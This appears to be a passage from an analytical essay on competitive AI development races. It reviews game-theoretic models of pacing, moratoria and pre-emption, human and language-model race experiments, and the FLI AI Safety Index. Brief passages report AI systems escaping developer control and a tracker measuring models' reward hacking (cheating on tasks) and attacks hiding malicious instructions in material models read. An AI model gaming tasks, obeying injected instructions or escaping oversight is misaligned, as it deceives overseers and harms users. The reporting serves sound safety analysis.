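Restraint can even make rivals speed up. When one developer falls back, each of the others has a better chance of the prize and therefore more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But each of them is now also in a closer contest with fewer serious competitors, so an extra month of head start improves its chances by more. In an appendix, Gan works out which effect is stronger when the developers are almost level and one holds back slightly. Rivals slow down if

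Π/B > N(N − 2),

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. With two developers the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, which is exactly the baseline value of Π/B, so slight restraint has no effect on rivals at all. With four developers the prize would have to be worth more than eight times B before they slowed down, and with five, more than fifteen times. The prediction by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals slow down when one firm commits itself is therefore least secure in a crowded field, unless the prize is enormous.

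But a careful developer can become safer without slowing its capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a developer that shifts computing power from serving customers to safety, so capability arrives on the same dates as before. In the baseline, the risk from full-speed development falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was lower to begin with. A developer could do this without losing its place in the research race, although it would have less to sell and might find it harder to pay for its next data centre. Gan's racing model leaves out both this option and the revenue a developer would lose by taking it.

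### Letting a rival deploy first

A developer can also hold back out of self-interest, because a rival's launch may show whether a new kind of AI is safe. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can each deploy a system now or later. Either system may prove unsafe and cause great harm, and the responsible firm pays for only part of that harm. A firm that deploys first wins a larger share of the market, and everyone learns whether its system is safe. A firm that waits can run tests, which may miss problems, and can watch its rival. Because most AI systems are built in similar ways, the two systems are likely to share some flaws, so one firm's launch helps show whether the other's system is safe.

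Competition can make the firms launch earlier or later than would maximise their joint profits. If tests are perfect, a launch reveals nothing new and both firms would do better to wait, but each may launch early to avoid losing customers. If tests are poor and the systems have the same flaws, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk, even when both would gain if both launched. As a system becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from launching too early to waiting too long, and eventually nobody launches early, with or without competition. These firms respond to danger, unlike the players in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because each is liable for some of the harm its own system causes.

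A careful developer that wants to launch first mainly has to consider how its rival will react. Choi and colleagues find that a rival's launch makes a firm more eager to launch too when the firm can learn more from its own tests than from that launch, because it gains little by watching and may lose the market. When a launch is more informative than a test, the firm has a stronger reason to wait. Better safety tests, which careful developers want for other reasons, could therefore weaken one of the incentives to follow.

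The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. This is reasonable for a chatbot that lies to its users, but much less so for an AI that has escaped its developer's control. A developer may also lose control of an AI before launching it. Waiting for others to launch therefore probably protects a follower from many product failures, but not from a catastrophe that starts at the leading firm.

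Choi and colleagues also argue that a firm should pay for the same fraction of the harm as it receives of the benefits. If customers gain twice as much from a system as the firm earns, the firm should pay for a third of any harm. This aligns the firms' joint interests with society's, but it doesn't stop them from racing each other. To prevent racing, Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the advantage of being first, making AI systems less alike or, where these are impractical, regulating deployment directly.

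### Safety audits and open research

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, the accord leaves the hurdle unchanged, so developers still put half their computing power into capability research.

Audits could still lower the risk by making developers devote more to safety. If every developer raised the share it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though developers would also raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. They would speed up because a safer race gives them less reason to delay. The Accord doesn't require that share, and Gan doesn't estimate how well the audits will work.

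The 54% is slightly lower than the 57% that results when one developer nearly stops. On these numbers, a leader that persuaded all its rivals to join it in a fivefold increase in safety spending would do a little more good than one that left the race. This is the model's strongest case for the race to the top, but the leader would need a great deal of influence over its rivals.

Better safety methods would also help, but racing developers would respond by speeding up, which would undo some of the gain. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if developers kept their current speed, but only to 66% once they sped up. Across the improvements that Gan tries, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. A careful developer that gives its safety methods away should expect some loss of this kind, but most of the benefit would remain.

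The model's most surprising result is that open research could slow the race as much as a common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would also disappear, because slowing down would involve the same trade-off for one developer as for the whole industry. When one of three developers working in secret slows down, it bears all of its own delay but removes only a third of the hazard. If all three shared their findings, its slowing down would cause only a third as much delay and still remove a third of the hazard. Each would then apply the 0.25% hurdle of the common rule.

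When OpenAI started, it encouraged its researchers to publish, but the result requires much more than that. Every developer has to take part, because one that published alone would give its research to its rivals and get nothing back. Gan notes that even a short lag before publication gives a developer a head start, that private research brings back the incentive to race, and that foreign rivals can read whatever American developers publish. The model also counts only the danger of losing control of AI, so it leaves out the possibility that open findings might help people who want to use AI to do harm.

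## When the leader can afford to slow down

In the basic race model, a leader can take only as much care as the runner-up's threat allows (the rule s = D/e), but it may be able to take more care if both can keep adjusting their speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, starts from Amodei's call for pacing and works out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

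### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

At every moment, each firm in the model chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is its total progress so far. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1, so a firm that stays at full speed eventually exceeds it.

No disaster can happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, one can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters happen) stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because a model that is too capable stays risky until safety catches up.

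In the model, a firm with capability A earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βA′), where A′ is its rival's capability. The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. The model leaves out harm to anyone other than the two firms, and a firm that cared about such harm would slow down more readily.

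Under the pacing strategy, the laggard always races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to hold back. The leader may slow to speed g as soon as it reaches the threshold, or race some distance past it and then pause until the laggard or the threshold catches up. Once the firms are level, they race if below the threshold, move at speed g if on it, and pause if slightly above it. If they are far above it, they race, because they would forgo growth during a long pause and still be in danger for most of it. Pacing therefore has to start before capability gets too far ahead of safety.

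### How dangerous racing has to be

A firm that slows from full speed to g gives up 1 − g units of capability per unit of time. If it slows alone, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α. If both firms slow, each also loses less to its rival's progress, so growth falls by only (1 − g)(α − β). In return, the frontier stays at the threshold and the hazard is zero.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on the effective hazard, which sums up the danger of racing from the threshold in a single number. It is the constant hazard that would make endless racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds three regimes:

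- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not. Even a firm that could count on its rival to pace would rather race.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) up to (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Between these two limits, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but universal racing no longer is. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

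In the paper's example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle regime. The leader is at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the laggard has 0.10. If both race, the leader's expected discounted profits are 0.3448 for each unit it currently earns.

Suppose the leader slows to 0.5 instead. The laggard catches up after 0.2 units of time, at a capability of 0.30. If the laggard keeps racing and the leader then races too, the leader gets only 0.3396, because it has given up its lead for a brief period of safety. If the laggard paces once it catches up, the model's formulas give the leader about 0.370. The slowdown therefore reduces what the leader gets by 1.5% or increases it by 7%, depending on what the laggard does next.

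The firms in the model know each other's strategies, but a real leader would have to guess. With these payoffs, slowing down is worthwhile if the leader sees at least a 17% chance that the laggard will pace once it catches up. This threshold is low, but it would be much higher if the effective hazard were close to 0.5.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, quotes an exchange that fits the middle regime. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

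### Who has to move first

In the pacing strategy, the leader slows down while the laggard is still racing. A leader that waits for everyone else to slow down first will never slow down. thezvi reads most of Anthropic's pacing offer as having this form.

A conditional offer works better between firms that are level. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm can promise to pace as long as the other does and to race forever after any breach. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the threat to race is credible, and it sustains pacing whenever both firms do at least as well by pacing forever as by racing forever.

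A short lead is also easier to give up than a long one. If the leader in the example were 0.40 ahead instead of 0.10, slowing down immediately would bring it only about 0.339, even if the laggard later slowed down too. The laggard would take four times as long to catch up, and the leader's profits would not grow in the meantime. The leader would do better to keep racing, at least for a while. A longer lead allows more safety in the basic race model, but here it means a bigger sacrifice, because the leader has to let the laggard catch up.

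The laggard's intentions matter as much here as in the basic model. A laggard that will certainly pace once it catches up gives even a selfish leader a reason to slow down. This is an argument for putting a careful developer in second place, provided it stays close and the leader believes it will pace. A careful leader gains less from slowing down if the laggard is reckless.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that keep to the threshold give up much less growth. In Gan's model, by contrast, developers speed up when racing becomes safer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also finds that faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, but in its model the smaller loss of growth from pacing has a greater effect. Racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances, so safety research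 can make mutual restraint easier but doesn't guarantee it.

### Hidden models and the value of information

Under the assumptions so far, each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. An extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for secret internal models by adding a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. Until a firm deploys a model, its rival can't see it, and the model creates neither profit nor danger.

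Hidden models make it more tempting to break an agreement to pace. A firm that secretly switches to full speed is (1 − g)L ahead by the time its rival finds out, and the rival can then race too but can't undo the lead. In the middle regime, the agreement holds only if the lag before the rival finds out is short enough. With the numbers from the example and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, the longest workable lag is about 0.61 units of time, or three times as long as the laggard took to catch up. At a hazard of 0.6, it is only about 0.09. Below the lower cutoff, the agreement fails however short the lag is, and at or above the upper cutoff, it holds for any lag.

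One remedy is an embedded evaluator, an outside body that works inside a developer and tracks its unreleased models. The paper's example is Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests frontier models. In this model of the race, the outside evaluators that Anthropic has offered to admit would help sustain pacing only if rivals learned what they found. A confidential report to the developer's own board would leave the temptation in place. The extension also omits the danger that a model escapes or does damage before its release, which is another reason to watch unreleased models.

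The case for openness is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous, because teams in the two models can use that information differently. A team that decides only once can use it to work out how much it must skimp on safety, but not to punish a rival for speeding up or reward one for slowing down. Firms that keep adjusting can punish and reward rivals in these ways, and a firm that expects its rival to notice a breach has less reason to commit one.

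*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that when developers reveal their capabilities, rivals may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but may cut corners to win if they learn that they are close. Publishing capabilities is therefore most dangerous when the race is close, as it was among the American developers in late 2026.

Information about conduct can also backfire if firms don't trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's companion model, a firm that stops can never restart, and only further development creates danger. If firms see each other stop immediately, and each knows the other is rational, the frontier never goes beyond the point where a firm would stop if its rival's capability were frozen. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is eventually certain.

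They then suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops racing. Faster news now has a drawback, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. In one of their examples, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop at all, which is enough to matter only because the example makes racing extremely dangerous. If one unit of time is a year, the two can still agree to stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive. When it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, both race forever. When it takes less than about seven months, a firm is willing to stop first, because a willing rival will soon follow. Partial transparency can therefore be worse than very little, at least between firms that trust each other this weakly.

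The stage of the race also matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two states racing to deploy AGI, predicts that reliable monitoring would reduce the pressure to rush early in the race, because a leader that knows its rival is far behind can take its time. Near the end, a laggard could learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose and might rush out an unsafe system. By then there may be no later moves in which to reward or punish anyone, so Armstrong and colleagues' single-decision model becomes the better guide. Transparency is most useful if it starts while the developers still have many decisions ahead of them.

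### Two models of rivalry between states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. In their game, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once between racing and pausing to maximise safety. A state that pauses slows down but can still win. They assume a 15% chance of a disaster that ruins both states if a racing state wins, and no such risk if a pausing state wins. They base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers.

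A safe victory is worth 1 to a state, and a disaster is worth −C. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W = 1, the loser gets nothing. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues let a disaster be much worse than losing. Their formulas give these ranges of C for a winner-takes-all race in which luck plays a fairly small part:

| Outcome | Evenly matched states | Frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both raced |
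|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

Evenly matched states face a problem of trust over a wide range of C, much like the one in the middle regime of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each would pause if it expected the other to, and would race otherwise. A strong frontrunner can justify pausing alone at a much lower C, but the laggard may then decide to race. When the frontrunner in the table pauses and the laggard races, the frontrunner's chance of winning drops from 88% to about 62%. The risk of disaster also drops, from 15% to about 6%, because a racing state now wins only 38% of the time.

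States in this game hold back only if the harm from losing control (C) is large enough relative to the advantage of winning (W). If W falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. More luck in the contest also makes restraint easier, as it usually does in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

If losing control means extinction, it is hard to see how any government could put C below 9. So a government that races anyway, if it fits this model at all, must doubt either that the outcome would be so bad or that the risk is anywhere near 15%. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, though they acknowledge that competition still dominates. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that several of them set up. But testing models is a much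 smaller step than pausing, so this is weak evidence that any state is close to a moratorium. Bessent's remark that the United States can't pause because China won't suggests that his government is at best in the range where its decision depends on trust.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, presents a more pessimistic model of pre-emption. The state that deploys AGI first incurs a cost I and, if the system is safe, wins a prize V. If there is a disaster, each state loses D, whoever caused it. If the system is safe with probability π, the leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. The disaster term cancels out, so a state prefers to deploy first whenever V is greater than I/π.

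For example, let I = 10, D = 100 and π = 0.8. A state then deploys first if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but it expects a profit only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If the prize is worth 30, deploying first has an expected payoff of −6, and letting the rival deploy first has an expected payoff of −20. If D rises, the region gets wider, because states would expect a loss on more of the prizes they would race for.

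The pre-emption model predicts restraint only if something changes the payoffs. One option is to make the deployer alone liable. The liability would have to equal 2D to align the deployer's decision with the interests of both states. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe, though a smaller sum would still help. The other option is to share the prize. In the example, giving the follower 40% would be enough to stop premature deployment.

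The two models differ on what waiting achieves. In the moratorium game, a state that pauses may still win and build a safe system, so its choice changes the chance of disaster. In the pre-emption model, a state that waits faces a rival's system that is exactly as dangerous as its own would have been. The moratorium game is more plausible when safety work can still make a difference, while the pre-emption model fits a final moment when both sides are ready and one of them is certain to deploy.

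Tan also considers a state that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. This belief increases the state's gain from going first by D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. In the example, if the state believes its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, the gain rises by 10. That cancels the entire downside of deployment, so the state would go first for any prize, however small. A larger potential disaster makes such a state more eager to deploy, which Tan calls the saviour's trap. He gives Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of people who reason this way about their own companies.

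If one developer really is safer and must either deploy first or let the other do so, deploying first lowers the risk. But if both developers believe they are the safer one, both will hurry, and at least one of them will be wrong.

### More rivals, and less agreement

The pacing model, the moratorium game and the pre-emption model each have only two players. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes are near the frontier, but a leader in late 2026 still had four American rivals close enough to catch up. If the leader thinks each rival is 80% likely to pace after catching up, and that they decide independently, the chance that all four will pace is only 41%.

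Cooperation can survive with more players. Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit on the frontier extends to any number of firms if everyone immediately sees who has stopped. Each firm that stops knows the remaining firms will notice, and the last one left then prefers to stop too. This reasoning fails if the news is delayed or incomplete. Roussel and colleagues, however, expect additional states to shrink the range in which a moratorium is rational.

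The least realistic assumption is probably that the players agree about how dangerous the technology is. Suppose the leader in the pacing example puts the effective hazard at 1.2 and the laggard puts it at 0.4. The leader will want to slow down and the laggard will want to race, whatever the other does. The laggard then catches up and pushes the frontier past the threshold. If the leader was three months ahead and safety advances at half of full speed, the leader's restraint keeps the frontier at a safe level for six months.

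A careful developer is likely to think the danger is greater than its rivals do, since a higher estimate of the danger is one of the main reasons to be careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. It warns of the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome for everyone. Better evidence about the danger could therefore help developers slow down as much as better monitoring would, provided the initially less worried developers find it convincing.

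Finally, in the pacing model, safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. Someone who agrees with Rinehart that people learn safety by building and correcting systems will object that a slower frontier also slows safety research. Anthropic's 14-day wait partly addresses this objection by exempting safety work. But a firm that holds back could also move researchers and computing power to safety, which would raise the threshold faster.

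In this example, pacing remains the better choice even if holding back slows safety progress considerably. Two level firms get 0.3448 each by racing and 0.40 each by pacing with safety progress at g = 0.5. If holding back reduced g, they would have to pace more slowly to stay on the threshold, but they would still do better than by racing unless g fell below 0.1, a loss of more than 80% of safety progress. The margin is much smaller near the lower cutoff. At an effective hazard of 0.6, racing becomes the better choice if g falls from 0.5 to below 0.4.

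## Whether leaders or laggards take more risks

In the pacing model, the laggard races to catch up while the leader decides when to slow down. If real laggards behave this way, a careful developer that falls behind may feel the same pressure to cut corners. But if it stays in front, its rivals will be behind and may take those risks instead.

Contest experiments in other settings give some support to this picture. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) summarises them as showing that people often take bigger risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes everything, though much depends on the details of the contest. Few experiments had tested people in a race where risky choices also bring faster progress, so Fernández Domingos and Han designed one.

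### A race between paired players

Participants played online in pairs, each in the role of a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

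Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in each round, whatever the rival did. It earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival, compared with 1 for choosing Safe, and 2 points against an Unsafe rival, compared with 0.6. But it risked a setback at the end, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player who chose it half the time faced half that risk. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback.

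These rules reward a player for being slightly less safe than the rival. Suppose the maximum risk is 90%, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 points. One Unsafe choice is enough to win and, even with a 10% chance of a setback, earns an expected 99 points. Nine Unsafe choices earn only about 12. But the rival can make the same calculation, so each player has a reason to take one more risk than the other.

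The design comes from evolutionary models by The Anh Han and others, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version. Each developer either always takes precautions or never does. A developer without precautions works s times as fast, but has probability p of losing all its gains in a disaster. When the prize is close and large, two reckless developers earn less than two careful ones if (1 − p)s < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. But a developer that is equally likely to meet a careful or a reckless rival earns more by being reckless if p is below 1 − 1/(3s).

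If recklessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between the two limits, developers would be better off if they all took precautions, but recklessness spreads. Cimpeanu and colleagues find that it spreads much less when a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few. They suggest that regulators could then influence the whole field by concentrating on the developers with many competitors.

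### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to affect how often they chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at either level of risk. The choice they made among six coin-toss gambles before the race didn't predict how they played.

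The experimenters added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the first two. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the others, so people may respond to risk when the difference is large enough. But the groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

With both predictions refuted, the experimenters looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Such exploratory analysis is weaker evidence than a preregistered test, because anyone who tries enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance. They concluded that people who fall behind are more likely to choose Unsafe, but the statistical support is thin. In a regression that accounts for each player's first choice, the association has a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. (A p-value is the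 probability of finding an association at least this strong if there were none.) In the same regression without the first choice, the p-value is 0.113.

The effect of position also depends on what both players did in the previous round. The coefficients of the regression with the significant result imply these changes for each step that a player is ahead:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe, per step ahead |
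|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 26% lower |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | 19% higher |
| Both chose Unsafe | 23% higher |

Players who were further ahead were more cautious only when they had just chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. In simpler regressions that estimated one effect of position across all situations, leaders took slightly more risks than laggards, but the difference was not statistically significant. The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is stronger than these results justify.

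The rival's previous choice was a better predictor of a player's next choice. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, and this association was significant in both full regressions (p = 0.002 and 0.001). *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data by another method and attributed 48% of that method's predictive power to the rival's last choice and 14% to the gap between the players, but its predictions were barely better than guessing. The association also weakens to p = 0.057 in the preregistered statistical model, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, so some of the apparent response to the rival may just be two similar people playing each other.

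If players do copy their rivals, a careful developer's example could make others more careful. But these results don't suggest that the developer has to be in the lead, since players' responses to a rival's Unsafe choice didn't differ significantly with who was ahead. That is slight evidence against Amodei's view that the leader's example has more influence, although a game between strangers for a few pounds is a poor test of it.

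Pham and colleagues found that winners were 16 percentage points less safe than losers over the whole race. The direction of this difference follows from the rules. Both players have the same number of rounds and each Unsafe choice adds half a step, so the outright winner is always the player who chose Unsafe more often. For the same reason, whoever is ahead at any point has taken more risks so far.

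A real developer can lead because it has better researchers or more computing power, and in the basic race model the leader can use that advantage to take precautions. Nobody in the experiment had such an advantage, so the results show, at most, how people behave after moving ahead or falling behind by taking risks. They can't show what a developer would do with a lead that came from its ability.

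The game probably also makes laggards more reckless than they would be if they feared extinction. In the game, a laggard that still loses is no worse off for having chosen Unsafe, and its rival's setback doesn't hurt it. A developer that expects an AI disaster to kill everyone has much more to lose by taking risks when it is behind.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including both original experimenters, published a study of language models playing the same game. They tested two small OpenAI models, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against copies of itself in 30 races, ten at each level of maximum risk. They compared the resulting 60 sequences of choices per model with 340 from the human players.

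Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with people at 56%. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. Opus was unusual in choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. People differed from one another far more than copies of any one model did.

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Of OpenAI's two models, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, three times as often as GPT-5-nano. A model's choices in a game are also weak evidence of how its developer's managers weigh safety against speed.

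The study has more to offer on position. In races with three to five players, the researchers gave the models different descriptions of the executive they were playing, some cautious and some fond of risk. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe at these rates:

| Description of the executive | Leading or tied for the lead | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
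| Moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| Fond of risk | 63% | 54% | 50% |

With no description, the leader was the most careful, as one would expect if falling behind encourages risk. When the description was of a risk-loving executive, the leader was the least careful. Pham and colleagues think this reversal probably comes from selection, because a copy that has already taken more risks is more likely to be in front, and it keeps taking them. The other OpenAI model behaved almost the same in every position. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way.

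A model may not correctly track whether it is behind. The researchers tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison, followed the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The models in the main comparison may do better, but the study doesn't report the same test for them.

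The researchers say the game doesn't capture the full situation of frontier developers. But the study shows how easily a link between position and risk can appear or reverse when the riskier players are also the faster ones. The same problem arises when comparing real companies.

### Safety grades and capability

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most complete published comparison of developers' safety practices. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI, also funded Han to study behaviour in AI races. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each company's overall score is the average of its area grades, where 4 is an A and 2 is a C. In December the institute still listed this summer edition as its latest.

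| Company | At or near the frontier in 2026 | Answered the institute's survey | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | Yes | No | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 | F |
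| Mistral | No | No | 0.33 | F |

The capability column roughly separates the five American developers from the rest, and does not rank companies as of the day the evidence closed. Events that summer suggest the top of the table is about right. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models because they could attack computer systems, and then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. So the two companies with the best safety grades also had models that the government considered unusually capable. DeepSeek, near the bottom of the table, had no model in the top ten of Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, when the institute chose its companies in April.

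Companies at or near the frontier score better on average, at 1.78 compared with 0.64 for the other four. Meta fits this pattern only loosely, with half of Anthropic's score, and xAI is the clearest exception. It scores below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies that are behind it in capability, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. The institute attributes the two Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation, which may explain their advantage over xAI. Regulation doesn't guarantee a good grade, though, since Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union.

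High scores are at least as closely associated with answering the survey as with being near the frontier. The five companies that answered have the five highest scores, averaging 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the others. This is partly because the Index counts a reply in a company's favour and uses the answers as evidence. Most of the other evidence is also material the companies chose to publish. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little, and that it can't verify what companies say about themselves.

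Tests of the models themselves don't depend on disclosure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker of such tests, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety start-up Gray Swan. The tracker measures reward hacking, which means getting a high score without really doing the task, and the seven models that did best on it were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra and Fable were also among the most capable models available. In November, *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter thezvi, put them level on one capability index and Astra three points behind Fable on another.

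Google did much better on another test. Attackers who hid malicious instructions in material the models had to read succeeded only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against two of its Gemini 4 models, the best results on the tracker. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper line, so some of the gap between Google's results may come from the models rather than the kind of safety tested. Either way, Google can rank near the top or the bottom depending on the test. A strong model may also cheat less because it can do the task honestly, so a low rate of cheating may reflect capability as much as caution.

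### Does leading make a developer careful?

Even a perfect correlation between capability and safety grades wouldn't show that leading makes a developer careful. By Amodei's account, Anthropic set out to be careful before it had any model to lead with, so its caution doesn't seem to have come from leading. Its reputation for safety may have contributed to its later success, as supporters of a race to the top would expect, or the two may be largely unrelated.

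Money could also produce both a lead and stronger safety practices. A rich developer can buy more computing power and pay for more testers, safety researchers and published reports. It also attracts more attention from governments and journalists, so it has more reason to show that it is careful. If this explanation is right, a wealthy company that slipped to second place would keep most of its safety practices, and a careful developer wouldn't need to lead to afford them.

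The grades also measure precautions, whereas risk depends on both a developer's precautions and its models' capabilities. If one developer's model can find and exploit unknown software flaws and another's can't, the first developer needs much stronger safeguards to be equally safe, so it could deserve a better grade and still be taking the larger risk. On existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The reviewers also criticised leading developers for weakening their pledges to pause.

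Changes over time might be more informative than a single set of grades. In the previous edition, reported by Fortune (2025) in December 2025, the same three companies were on top, xAI was fourth and Meta sixth. By the following summer, Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh. xAI may have fallen partly because it did not answer the survey, for the first time since the Index's first edition. These changes would be evidence about the effect of leading only if they followed changes in capability, and two editions are too few to tell whether they did. A better test would be to follow one developer as it gained or lost the lead for a reason unrelated to its own caution, such as a delayed delivery of chips, and check whether it then spent more or less time testing its next model.

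## What a careful developer gains by being at the frontier

A developer that is already careful might do more good by leading. It could study the most capable models, where new dangers may appear first, and use its position to raise its rivals' standards. These benefits justify leading only if they are clearly larger for the leader than for a close second.

### Why safety research might need frontier models

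Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) names the need to do safety research on frontier models as a major reason for the company's existence. Anthropic gives four arguments:

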